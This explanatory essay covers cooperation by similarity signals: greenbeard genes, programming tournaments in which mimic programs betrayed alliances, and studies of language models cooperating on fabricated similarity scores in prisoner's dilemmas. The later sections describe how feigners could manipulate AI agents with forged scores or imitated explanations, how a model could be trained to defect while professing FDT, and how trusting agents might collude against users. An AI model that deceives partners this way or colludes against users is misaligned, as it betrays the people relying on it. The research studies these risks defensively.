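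Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues note that these mutations don't appear in the wild strains that researchers have sequenced. They think selection probably removes these cheats whenever they develop without normal partners. Other cheats can sporulate well by themselves, so the species isn't free of cheating. Earlier experiments suggest that recognising matching signals protects cooperators against some cheats.

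Tags also vary widely among wild amoebae. Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues found in *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba* (2017) that natural differences in the Tgr genes predict which strains will cooperate with each other. A cheat that can exploit only partners with a matching tag has fewer victims in such a population, as in Jansen and van Baalen's model.

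In fission yeast, the signal and the help are harder to separate. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* (Wu and Han, 2026) describes a gene, *gsf2*, that makes cells stick together in clumps that protect them from acid. Some cells without the gene get into the clumps anyway and reduce the growth of the cells that made them. These intruders are not false beards, because they lack the sticky protein that serves as the label.

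A yeast cell can look like a cooperator only by making a protein that also helps hold the clump together, so most cheats, which lack the gene for it, stay outside. When Wu and Han mixed the two types equally, cells with the gene made up more than 80% of the clumps after 36 hours. When cheats made up only about 1% of the mixture, their share held steady in normal conditions and fell under acid stress.

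Side-blotched lizards have a cycle that might be mistaken for one of imitation. Males have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each color goes with a different way of competing for territory and mates. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* explains that aggressive orange males do better than cooperative blue ones, blue males do better than yellow ones that sneak matings, and yellow males do better than orange ones. Field records from 1990 to 2013 fit this pattern.

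Stephens (2006), in *Greenbeards with blue throats shed new light*, reported research that identified cooperation among blue-throated males as the first evidence of green-beard altruism in a vertebrate. But Traulsen and Nowak note that genetic constraints seem to keep throat colour linked to behaviour. Blue males lose ground to orange rivals, which have a different signal, rather than to defectors with blue throats.

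## Who wins when anyone can write the program?

In two tournaments, programmers formed alliances whose programs were meant to recognise and help one another, but some members secretly submitted programs that only imitated the alliance's. Both tournaments used a game that Zvi Mowshowitz had played in a college class and described in *The Darwin Pregame* (2017) and two related posts.

### The Darwin Game

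About 30 students each submitted a program, and each program began with 100 copies in a shared pool. In every round the copies met in random pairs and played 102 turns. On each turn both programs named a number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number. Otherwise both scored zero. A program's share of all the points in one round became its share of the pool in the next. The student with the most copies after 200 rounds won.

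Two programs that take turns playing 2 and 3 average 2.5 points each, the most they can get by sharing equally. If one program attacks by playing 3 every time, the other's best reply on any one turn is to play 2, so the game is a bargaining problem rather than a strict prisoner's dilemma.

David, Mowshowitz's main rival for the class prize, used the class mailing list to recruit a large group. The members agreed that their programs would open with 2, 0, 2. Each program would then cooperate for the rest of the meeting if its opponent had opened the same way, and play 3 if not. Mowshowitz calls these programs CliqueBots. With enough of them, the outsiders would die out and the members would share the victory.

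David and two others broke the agreement. Their programs, which Mowshowitz calls MimicBots, sent the signal and cooperated with the clique, but also cooperated with outsiders. The table shows each type's expected payoff per turn after the opening moves.

| Opponent | CliqueBot | MimicBot |
|---|---|---|
| Any program that opens with 2, 0, 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Outsider that gives in to attackers | 3 | 2.5 |
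| Outsider that alternates 2 and 3 against attackers | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Outsider that answers every 3 with a 3 | 0 | 2.5 |

If all outsiders either gave in completely or never gave in, a CliqueBot would outscore a MimicBot only if more than five in six outsiders gave in.

A feigner in Ada's game takes 3 points and leaves her with 0, but a CliqueBot lost nothing when it met a MimicBot. The MimicBots instead evaded the obligation to attack outsiders. Attacking usually lowered the attacker's own score but helped everyone who used the signal by shrinking the rest of the pool, so the MimicBots benefited from the attacks without making any themselves.

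Mowshowitz recalls that the three MimicBots went from 100 to about 130 in the first round, while the CliqueBots fell to about 98. His own program, which sent no signal and offered everyone an even split, rose to about 109. The CliqueBots then died out, leaving the MimicBots and Mowshowitz's program to take over the pool. Mowshowitz's program was slowly shrinking when the game ended, and David's MimicBot finished fourth, so one of the other two MimicBots won.

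Mowshowitz thinks the clique would have wiped out everyone else if it had had about two more loyal members. One of his readers built a simple model with a similarly sharp tipping point. When CliqueBots made up 28% of the pool, they won if 31% of the pool gave in to attackers and 41% fought back, but lost if 30% gave in and 42% fought back. Another reader, before seeing the result, suspected that someone would win by defecting from the clique.

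### The Clone Army

In *The Darwin Game* (2020), LessWrong user lsusr announced a new version with the same payoffs. This time, programs had access to the round number and their opponent's code. A program that met its own copy automatically got 2.5 points per turn. Each meeting lasted 100 turns, and 54 programs took part, including many simple ones that lsusr added.

A player called Vanilla_cabs proposed an alliance that would correct the classroom clique's mistake. Members would all submit CloneBot, a program that checked whether its opponent had the same code. "No way to cheat that!" Vanilla_cabs wrote. Clones would alternate 2 and 3 with each other from the first turn, using a fair rule to settle who started with 3. They would treat outsiders more and more harshly from round 10 to round 60.

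The treaty expired in round 90. By then, the members expected their clones to have eliminated everyone else, leaving the clones to fight one another for first place. Each member could therefore add a private section of code for that contest. The check ensured that this section could not run early but did not examine its contents.

Players pledged to join if there were at least six members. Ten signed up. Eight submitted working clones, one submitted nothing, and the tenth, Multicore, submitted a mimic.

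### How EarlyBirdMimicBot got in

Multicore saw the clones as a threat and asked to join after learning that outsiders would not get to see the code. Vanilla_cabs later admitted feeling unable to refuse a latecomer, because the alliance seemed dangerously close to its minimum size. Multicore then spent more than eight hours looking for a way past the check, and finally included the shared text in a form that the check accepted as identical but the computer mostly skipped as a comment. The program that ran was Multicore's own. Ben's program with the reassuring comment also exploited the difference between what a program contains and what it does.

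EarlyBirdMimicBot, as Multicore called it, cooperated with the clones exactly as they did with each other, but it also cooperated with outsiders. As the clones became more aggressive, they and the outsiders prevented each other from scoring. EarlyBirdMimicBot gained its advantage by staying out of this conflict and continuing to collect points from both. A commenter on lsusr's report on rounds 21 to 500 of an unofficial run stressed that the mimic helped the clones as much as they helped it.

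A lead in the game also tends to grow. Suppose two cooperative programs score 250 points against their own copies but only 247 against each other, because they take a few turns to coordinate. If one has 60% of the pool and the other has 40%, they average 248.8 and 248.2 points, so the larger one keeps gaining. In a comment on lsusr's conclusion to *The Darwin Game* (2020), Mowshowitz, who also entered the 2020 game, wrote that what mattered was reaching the cooperative endgame with the largest share.

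Multicore had advantages besides mimicry. Two acquaintances had entered programs designed to let EarlyBirdMimicBot take 3 points a turn from them. EarlyBirdMimicBot also gave way to stubborn attackers in the early rounds, when many other programs lost points by fighting them. The result therefore doesn't show how much mimicry alone was worth.

Other members besides Multicore also meant to cheat. Vanilla_cabs had deliberately left a weakness in an early version of the code to find out who would report it. Of the three members who saw that version, only Lanrian reported the weakness. Taleuntum and philh had planned to exploit it. After Vanilla_cabs removed it, those two looked for another, found none, and submitted genuine clones. The check thus turned two would-be mimics into loyal members, much as the theory of exact-copy checks predicts, but a single mimic getting through was enough to exploit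 the group.

### The player who refused to join

A player called Measure objected to the alliance from the start. Measure argued that if all the clones kept their word, they would eliminate the others and then face the same contest among themselves. Players would prefer that the alliance did not exist, but if it did, each would be better off joining. Measure called this "a straightforward example of a bad equilibrium" and asked how surprised the members would be if someone got past the check and betrayed them.

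MeasureBot did well by predicting what simple opponents would do and taking as many points from them as it could. It also gave in to persistent attackers until round 10, because those attackers were unlikely to last.

MeasureBot's most unusual victim was AbstractSpyTreeBot, whose author had published the code in advance. AbstractSpyTreeBot predicted opponents by running their code, which exposed it to attack. According to lsusr's report on the first two rounds, MeasureBot's code detected that it was being run and altered AbstractSpyTreeBot to play 0 from then on, so MeasureBot could play 5 on every turn.

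MeasureBot probably succeeded less because of this trick than because of how it handled simple programs. AbstractSpyTreeBot was one of 54 programs, so MeasureBot played against it in only about 2% of its early games. MeasureBot did better in an unofficial run without AbstractSpyTreeBot.

### The official result and the alternate timelines

Only the third run of the tournament was official. Faults in lsusr's software spoiled the first two, which lsusr published as "alternate timelines". One left out AbstractSpyTreeBot by mistake, and the other, which lsusr called the Mutant Game, had several bugs.

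| Run | Winner | What happened to the clones |
|---|---|---|
| Official tournament | EarlyBirdMimicBot, alone after round 1,208 | All eight died between rounds 43 and 49 |
| Alternate timeline without AbstractSpyTreeBot | EarlyBirdMimicBot, first of four survivors at round 500 | All eight died between rounds 42 and 60 |
| Mutant Game | CliqueZviBot, Taleuntum's clone | They outlasted the outsiders, then fought one another |

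In the official tournament, MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds. EarlyBirdMimicBot then overtook it, and MeasureBot died in round 436. In the alternate timeline without AbstractSpyTreeBot, MeasureBot was third of the four survivors, behind Mowshowitz's BendBot.

A short program by a player called Insub came second in the official tournament. It belonged to no alliance and tried to reach an even split with any opponent. BendBot, similarly cooperative, came third. So honest outsiders outlasted every loyal clone, just as Mowshowitz's program had outlasted the CliqueBots in the classroom. The clones' aggressive play against outsiders may have hurt them more than the mimic did.

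The Mutant Game shows that a mimic doesn't always win. EarlyBirdMimicBot survived until the treaty expired but died in round 243, and the clone that won belonged to a player who had originally planned to betray the alliance. Mowshowitz attributed the odd course of the unofficial runs largely to faulty code, so the Mutant Game is weak evidence about how an alliance would do under the intended rules.

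### Why the alliances could not stop the mimics

To recognise fellow members, the classroom clique checked a program's three opening moves and the Clone Army checked a stretch of text. Neither check tested how a program treated outsiders, which was what distinguished a loyal member from a mimic. A MimicBot could behave perfectly in every meeting with a CliqueBot and still break the agreement in all its other games.

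In 2020, a clone could in principle have tested how an opponent behaved by running the opponent's code against an imaginary outsider. But lsusr guaranteed only 0.05 seconds for 100 moves, and running unfamiliar code risked an attack like MeasureBot's. In the classroom, programs couldn't read each other's code.

Once the alliances discovered the betrayal, they had no way to expel the betrayers. After the first round, the CliqueBots' programmers worked out what David had done and complained on the message board, but their programs went on cooperating with his. Multicore explained the trick publicly after entries had closed but before lsusr ran the game. The other members congratulated Multicore but could no longer change their programs. The programs also could not remember their earlier meetings. Mowshowitz guessed that in a second game, his classmates would not have trusted one another enough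 to form a clique unless they could enforce the agreement outside the game.

Nobody gained by turning on the clones when the treaty ended in round 90 of the official tournament, because no clones survived that long. But the end date still mattered, because each member needed private code for the planned final contest, so the check could not simply require two whole programs to match. This let Multicore build the mimic. Two other members had used their private code to plan an alliance within the alliance, in which one would eventually let the other take all the points.

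A known end point had a more direct effect in a 2014 tournament, where 11 programs played a 100-turn prisoner's dilemma and could simulate each other. The most successful programs simulated an opponent to see whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. In 963 of 1,000 runs, three such programs cooperated to the end and tied for first place. In another 32, a program called TatForTit won by defecting just before the end, while its last remaining rival was still cooperating. Checking how an opponent would behave protected these programs much better than a password protected the CliqueBots, but they could still occasionally be exploited near the known last turn.

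### When every program could read every other

An earlier LessWrong tournament was closer to Ada and Ben's problem. Each of its 21 programs played a single prisoner's dilemma against every other. A program could read its opponent's code and had ten seconds to decide. The rules banned entrants from copying each other's code, which ruled out an alliance like the Clone Army.

One entrant tried a simpler deception. The entrant announced a program that would cooperate only with programs that cooperated with an unconditional cooperator, but submitted one that defected against exactly those programs. It would have defected against anyone who had adapted to the announcement, although a program that read its code correctly could have avoided this.

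Reading opponents' code helped surprisingly little. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three programs, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored it and chose at random. Many of their rivals tried to predict them by running them, but a program that chooses at random may cooperate in a trial run and then defect in the real game. Some of the more elaborate entries also prepared for equally elaborate opponents, though much of the field was very simple.

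Luck accounted for part of the result. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 points, a wider spread than the gap between first and third place. A reader ran the tournament another 100 times, and the original winner came third on average. First place went to an entry by a player called Quinn, which cooperated with unconditional cooperators and defected against nearly everyone else.

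Quinn's program also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that tried to run it twice would exceed the time limit and score nothing. The delay gained Quinn no points but lowered a rival's score by one. Such spite makes sense in a contest for first place, and in the Darwin Games, where a program grows only by outscoring the average. It would be pointless for Ada, who wants as many points as she can get and doesn't care whether Ben gets more.

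Results also depend heavily on who enters. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the 1980s, and Tit for Tat, which copies its opponent's last move, won both. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) restored the surviving programs from the second tournament. *A new preprint* (2025), by the same researchers, reports a contest with more than 250 strategies in which Tit for Tat did not win and the best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th. Most of the programs that placed higher had learned their strategies through automated training.

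The two Darwin Games are an even narrower sample. Each had only one official run, and the players in the second had read about the first, so the second betrayal was not an independent discovery. The most useful comparison would be to rerun the 2020 tournament without EarlyBirdMimicBot, which would show whether the clones could have won if every member had been loyal. Multicore suggested this, and lsusr has published the code, but Multicore doubted they would find the time.

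## Do AI models respond to real similarity or to the label?

The programs in these tournaments followed instructions fixed in advance. A language model decides what to do from a description of the game, so anyone who writes part of that description can tell the model that its opponent thinks as it does. A feigner only has to supply a high number next to the word "similar" if the model cooperates whenever it sees one, whereas a model that cooperates only when it has good evidence that the two choices are linked would require him to produce that evidence.

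### Raising the stated similarity

Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Ada and Ben's. They told each model to maximise its own points and called the two options A0 and A1, not "cooperate" and "defect". They also told it that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, meaning how similarly the two reason about the same strategic problem, and that the other agent would see this too. They raised the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten answers at each step.

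When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model defected essentially every time except GPT-4o, the oldest. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had already found that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. The table shows the results when the prompt stated a similarity.

| Model | Response as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From always defecting to always cooperating, with a sharp switch |
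| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From always defecting to always cooperating, over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From always defecting to always cooperating |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Mixes the two options at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

The six models that went from full defection to full cooperation began to cooperate fully between 60% and 80%. Each step had only ten answers, so the intermediate rates are imprecise, often by about 15 percentage points. The difference between a model that always defects and one that always cooperates is much too large to be chance.

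The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated for selfish reasons. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to search it for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own points was an important justification for every model at every level of stated similarity, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the stated similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers.

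Some answers reproduced calculations that Ada might make. Gemini worked out a threshold of 50% and found that the opponent's independent strategy cancels out. In one answer at 80% similarity, Claude calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4, which is correct if 80% is the probability that the two choices match.

In another answer at 80%, Claude argued that both players would recognise defection as the dominant option, so both would defect. It reasoned the same way at 100%, as did GPT 5.4 mini. In these answers, the models accept that similar players will choose alike, but use the ordinary argument for defecting to work out what that choice will be. Claude may have cooperated less at the highest levels because, when an opponent is exactly like you, it's tempting to solve the game first and then assume that the opponent has found the same solution.

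### The b-similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues define a new kind of equilibrium using b, the probability that when one player switches strategy, another will follow by making the same switch. A strategy that everyone uses is a b-similarity equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by switching, given that the others may follow.

In Ada and Ben's game, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection when b is below 1/2 and mutual cooperation when b is above 1/2. When b is exactly 1/2, any strategy that both players share is an equilibrium.

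When b is 0, the definition matches that of a Nash equilibrium, because nobody else reacts to the switch. When b is 1, the players are exact copies and must choose the strategy that is best if everyone uses it. For two players, an equilibrium falls short of that best shared outcome by at most 1 − b times the gap between the game's highest and lowest payoffs. Some games have no equilibrium at certain values of b, but every symmetric game with two players and two options has one.

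The theory predicted several of the models' responses well. If a partner's cooperation is worth 5 points instead of 2, the similarity threshold for cooperating falls from 50% to 20%, and at 10 points it falls to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached almost full cooperation at stated similarities between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and it made no real difference to the models' responses. With its reasoning effort set high, Gemini switched sharply from defecting to cooperating, much as it should according to the theory.

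The theory was less accurate with three players. In one game, each player could contribute 1 point to a pool, which the rules multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among all three. Each contribution therefore returns half a point to every player, so a player gains by contributing if she expects, on average, more than one of the other two to follow her. This again puts the threshold at 50%. Gemini contributed at high rates once the stated similarity reached 60%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude never contributed.

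Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity, the other two will both follow only a quarter of the time. That may explain the models' caution, but it doesn't justify it, because each follower helps the contributor whether or not the other follows.

The researchers offer the equilibrium as a description of how models behave, not as a standard of rationality. The equilibrium also takes b as given. Suppose Ada reads that she and Ben are 90% similar. By cooperating, she gains 0.8 points on average if the figure is right, but loses 1 point if it's made up and Ben's choice is unrelated to hers.

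She can allow for this by multiplying the stated figure by the probability that it is genuine. If she treats a false score as evidence of no link at all, a score of 90% justifies cooperating only if it is at least 56% likely to be genuine, and a score of 60% only if it is more than 83% likely to be genuine. A careful agent can therefore take a similarity score into account even when she can't fully verify it, but she should pay close attention to where it comes from.

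### Scores that carry no information

To find out whether models do this, Kundu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five of them. In the prompt, they described ten tests that both agents had supposedly taken and specified which one the percentage similarity score came from. The tests included moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire, career interests and expert-level academic questions. One test was the same prisoner's dilemma with the same similarity statements, so its score measured exactly the similarity a player needs to know about.

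Two other sources measured nothing about the agents, because an outside process flipped a coin or rolled a die for each agent and recorded the results as that agent's answers. The prompt said the process ignored anything the agents wrote themselves, and it gave the rate at which random answers would agree, about 49% for the coin. It also told the models to think hard about how important the test was for their decision.

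Models responded much as they had when the prompt gave no source for the score, except that they began to cooperate at slightly lower scores when the test was the game itself, a set of questions about decision theory, or the academic exam. Claude also became more consistent, cooperating more as the score rose and generally at high rates from 60% upwards.

Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the coin and die scores, which had nothing to do with either player, as noise. Even so, when the random sequences matched perfectly, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini and Claude, the other two models that used similarity scores, responded to the random scores as they did to others. GPT 5.4 mini defected whatever the source of the score, so random scores could not mislead it.

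Kundu and colleagues liken the cooperation at 100% to superstition and to people's readiness to help strangers who share their birthday. A more charitable explanation is that a model might treat a perfect match as evidence of some hidden connection between the agents, because two long random sequences will almost never be identical. That wouldn't explain why Gemini and Claude also cooperated at lower scores.

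In a further test, Gemini, Grok and Qwen still cooperated when the prompt said that a similarity score had been computed but was not available for display. That statement doesn't indicate that the score is high, and a feigner could make it truthfully after measuring his similarity to Ada and finding none.

Some models also responded to how the score was worded. When the researchers presented the same score as a difference instead of a similarity ("30% different" rather than "70% similar"), Claude always defected, Gemma defected unless the difference was zero, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini barely changed. A feigner who can choose the wording would naturally present the score as a similarity.

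A score is useful to Ada only if it helps her predict Ben's move in this game. Otherwise it may be just a "persuasive label", as Kundu and colleagues put it. Oesterheld and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the score was credible and depended on how the players' policies behave. These experiments tested models without that guarantee, and most of the models that responded to the score acted as if they had it.

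### When the scores are real

The researchers had made up the percentages in these tests. They also calculated real percentages by giving the same five models 150 questions from each of four of the tests and comparing their answers. In a second method, they showed one model another model's answers, explanations or both, and asked it to rate how similar the other's decision-making was to its own. The judging model didn't see its own answers and didn't know that the rating would affect a later game. Each pair then played the prisoner's dilemma, seeing only the similarity score.

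Most scores were high, between 62% and 99%. The exception was the agreement rate on Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test on which the models often gave different answers. Yet when models read each other's answers and explanations on that exam, they rated themselves as highly similar.

The table shows the average payoff across the models. Mutual defection would give 1 and mutual cooperation 2.

| Source of the questions | Rate of agreement | Rating from answers and explanations | Rating from answers only | Rating from explanations only |
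|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory problems | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Personality questionnaire | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Academic exam | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

The models defected almost all the time when they relied on the rate of agreement on the academic exam. Against the same opponents, the average rose to about 1.6 when the models relied instead on their own ratings of that exam.

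Explanations particularly influenced the ratings. Every model gave lower ratings when it saw only the other's answers, and the drop was large on the personality questionnaire. Two models can explain themselves in a similar careful, step-by-step style and still disagree about what to do. A feigner could exploit this by writing explanations in Ada's style, which is easier than predicting all her answers.

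GPT 5.4 mini shows that a high score can mislead other agents even when nobody is feigning. It was one of the five models, so its real scores were mostly high too, but it defected at every stated similarity. A partner that cooperates at 80% would cooperate with it and get 0. GPT is more like the person who announces FDT in good faith and then defects than like a feigner, because it didn't answer the questions to win anyone's cooperation.

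An overall average payoff close to 2 can hide this sort of exploitation. If four of the five models always cooperate and GPT always defects, the average over all pairs of different models is 1.8, which matches the highest figure in the table. But GPT gets 3 points from each partner, while each of the others averages 1.5.

### Shared reasoning and shared identity

Besides seeing a similarity score, an agent may learn that its opponent is the same model. It might infer from this that the two will reason alike, or it might favour its own kind without expecting anything in return.

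In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in controlled experiments. When the other player's choices were correlated with the model's own, the model cooperated as much with a stranger as with another instance of itself. They conclude that models cooperate with copies because they infer that the copies will act as they do, not because they share an identity.

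This is good news for the theory of superrational cooperation, since the models seem to respond to the right thing, which is whether the other player will reach the same conclusion. It doesn't contradict Kundu and colleagues, who found that models often fail to check whether they have any evidence of this. In the experiments by Za and colleagues, the prompt told the model whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. A stranger who could convincingly claim such a correlation would get the same cooperation as a real copy, and would gain nothing more by pretending to be the same model.

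Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, came closer to feigning by lying to models about their opponent's identity. They had two different models play a 20-round game. In each round, each player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a common pool, which was then multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. In some games they told each model only that it was playing another AI agent, and in others they falsely told it that it was playing itself. GPT-4o, for example, might be told that it was playing GPT-4o when its opponent was Claude Sonnet 4.

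For each point a player contributes, it loses 0.2 points after receiving its own share of the pool, and the other player gains 0.8. In a single round, a player would therefore gain by contributing if it expected the other to copy it more than a quarter of the time. A player that really believed it was playing a close copy of itself should have contributed everything.

The false name raised contributions under some instructions and lowered them under others. Long and Teplica also told each model to prioritise the common good, to prioritise its own payoff, or just to play by the rules. In their first experiment, pairs told to prioritise the common good contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round when told they were playing themselves. Pairs told to be selfish contributed 2 to 3 points more according to the results table, although a sentence in the paper describes a decrease. Pairs with neutral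 instructions contributed up to half a point more.

A selfish model may have expected a copy to return its contributions, and a public-spirited one may have trusted a copy less than a stranger, but these are guesses. The effects largely disappeared in a second experiment, where the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating them each round and no longer asked for reasons. Only two of the 36 differences then reached 1 point, and both were decreases. A feigner who relied on the model's name alone could not have predicted whether using it would help.

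Long and Teplica lied to both players in the same way, and neither player was trying to exploit the other. So their experiment shows how models respond to a false label, but not how well they resist an opponent who chose the label to influence them.

In another experiment, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, 2026) truthfully told 13 models that the other player was running the same model, then had separate copies play various single-round games without communicating. They scored the results so that 0 meant the payoff from the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and 1 meant the best possible joint payoff. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and two other kinds of game, and Gemini 3.5 Flash generally did better. Most of the smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma.

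The researchers compared these scores with the theoretical equilibrium rather than with the same models playing strangers, so some of the cooperation may have had nothing to do with the label. Small models especially may cooperate because they misunderstand the game. But the results from other games support the idea that copies tend to choose alike. Having the same model on both sides helped when the players needed to match. It hurt in games where both players do best by choosing different options, and several small models scored below −0.5 in those games, close to the worst possible score.

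### Inferring similarity from past play

Ada doesn't have to rely on what someone else says about Ben if she can see how he has behaved. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied agents that infer similarity for themselves. When these agents planned ahead carefully in simplified social dilemmas, they consistently reached stable cooperation, whereas ordinary game theory predicts mutual defection.

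The researchers explain this with a model of an agent that is uncertain about its own decision procedure and everyone else's. Such an agent learns about itself by deliberating. If it decides to cooperate and has found that its partner behaves similarly, its decision is evidence that the partner will cooperate too. This is the reasoning EDT recommends. The researchers call the resulting stable outcome an embedded equilibrium and propose it as a replacement for the Nash equilibrium.

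According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents in this work saw either the full record of their earlier play with the partner or a record of how each of them had played against the same scripted opponents. They deliberately withheld such evidence from their own models and gave them only a number. A model given only a score of 80% can't tell whether it came from the prisoner's dilemma or from coin tosses, so it can't judge whether the score is relevant, as it could if it saw the record.

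A record is harder to fake than a number, but Ben could still build one that misleads Ada. If they first play scripted opponents with nothing at stake, he can simply make the moves he expects her to make. If they have played each other for points, he has to cooperate with her to look similar, so he can exploit her only in a round he knows is the last. The record protects Ada until then, but in that round it can make her easier to exploit, because the longer Ben has matched her choices, the more confident she will be that he will match the next one.

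### Which decision theories models favour

Whether a model responds to similarity at all depends on how it makes decisions. Several recent models endorse theories that recommend cooperating with copies. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct decision theory in all 100 trials. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably. The questions that measure these attitudes mostly contrast EDT with CDT, and FDT usually gives the same answer as EDT.

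If nearly every leading model says it follows FDT, Ada learns very little when an agent says so. A sincere FDT agent and a feigner built on the same model would both give that answer without needing to lie. She would learn more from an agent that said it followed CDT, because she could expect it to defect.

Training can also change a model's decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of the same model reading the same prompt. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that score well. Each payoff was one point lower than in Ada and Ben's game, which doesn't affect the argument.

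For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 responses and scored each by its average result against the other 15. They reinforced the responses that beat the group's average and discouraged the rest. Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate. With Ada's payoffs, the scores are as follows:

- Each cooperator meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, and averages about 1.47 points.
- Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors, and averages 2.6 points.
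- The average for the whole group is 1.75.

Training therefore reinforces the four defectors and discourages the 12 cooperators. If all 16 cooperate, none scores above average, so training leaves the model unchanged. Over many rounds the model learns to defect, and its copies get 1 point each instead of 2.

The change spread beyond the training games. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On a set of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. When asked 20 times whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin in a prisoner's dilemma, Kimi never answered yes before training and answered yes 18 times afterwards.

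Even so, the new view depended on how the researchers asked. When they asked whether the forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, the trained model answered no all 20 times. In its reasoning, it persuaded itself to agree with most of the forum's users that cooperation is rational. A model's professed theory may therefore be partly a response to the question, which is another reason not to rely on it to predict what the model will do.

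A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that reinforcement learning need not always favour CDT. It does in this case because the copies randomise separately. If training fixed the randomness so that both copies always took the same action, cooperating would score 2 and defecting would score 1, so training would reinforce cooperation.

The researchers who trained Kimi designed their experiment so that they could observe the effect with few resources. They think it very unlikely that companies train their released models on games like these. They expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker and less consistent in ordinary multi-agent training, though there may be far more of that training. They also think developers might easily override the effect by training for the decision theory they want.

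In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans found a related effect. They trained a model to earn as many points as possible against a cooperative opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model learned to defect, and it also became more selfish in other tasks, including one where a player simply decides how much money to share.

These results make a model's name weaker evidence of how it will act. Two agents may both truthfully say that they run Kimi K2.6, but if someone has trained one of them further, it may defect where the other cooperates. The trained model in the experiment more often said that it favoured CDT, so it was at least open about its views, but nobody had rewarded it for concealing them. A developer who wanted a feigner could train the model to defect while still praising FDT.

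### Fabricated scores and other safeguards

No published experiment appears to have tested a language model against an opponent that actively feigned similarity. In all of these studies, the cue came either from the researchers or from answers that nobody had written to deceive. The experiments show that many models are open to this kind of deception, but they don't measure how often it would succeed or whether models would become more suspicious after falling for it.

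The ratings of explanations would be a natural place to start. Researchers could tell one model that another will read its explanations and cooperate if they seem familiar, and reward it for defecting successfully. They could compare the first model's results with those of a model that wrote its explanations honestly, and test whether the reader does better when it knows the writer has a motive to mislead.

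Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated similarity signals to manipulate deployed AI agents, and they advise against relying on unverifiable signals. They also note that publishing such tests could make later ones less informative, because future models may learn to recognise them. Real similarity is risky too, since agents that trust one another might collude against their users or other people.

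They also compared similarity scores with four other ways of encouraging cooperation, using results from Tewolde and colleagues. None of the four requires the players to think alike.

- With a contract, the players agree on enforceable promises or payments. If Ben has to pay 1.5 points for defecting, he gets 1.5 by exploiting Ada and 2 by cooperating.
- With mediation, the players can hand their decisions to a third party. The mediator might cooperate for both players if both hand over their decisions, and defect for Ada if only she does. Ben then gets 2 by joining her and at most 1 by staying out.
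- With reputation, Ada can see how Ben has treated other partners.
- With repetition, she can respond in later rounds to how he has treated her.

Contracts gave the best results. Scores based on agreement about moral dilemmas or personality came second, with players gaining about 72% of what they could have gained by moving from mutual defection to full cooperation. Mediation, reputation and repetition followed in that order. When the models produced the scores themselves, the results ranged from as good as contracts to somewhere between reputation and repetition, depending on the questions and on what information the judging model received. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different models.

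It also provides little evidence about how these methods would fare against feigners, since nobody forged a score. A forged score could make Ada lose by cooperating, whereas a contract or a mediator would protect her even if Ben had lied about his decision theory. Both need someone to enforce them, which Ada and Ben don't have in the original game. With an enforcer, she could cooperate without estimating how alike they are.
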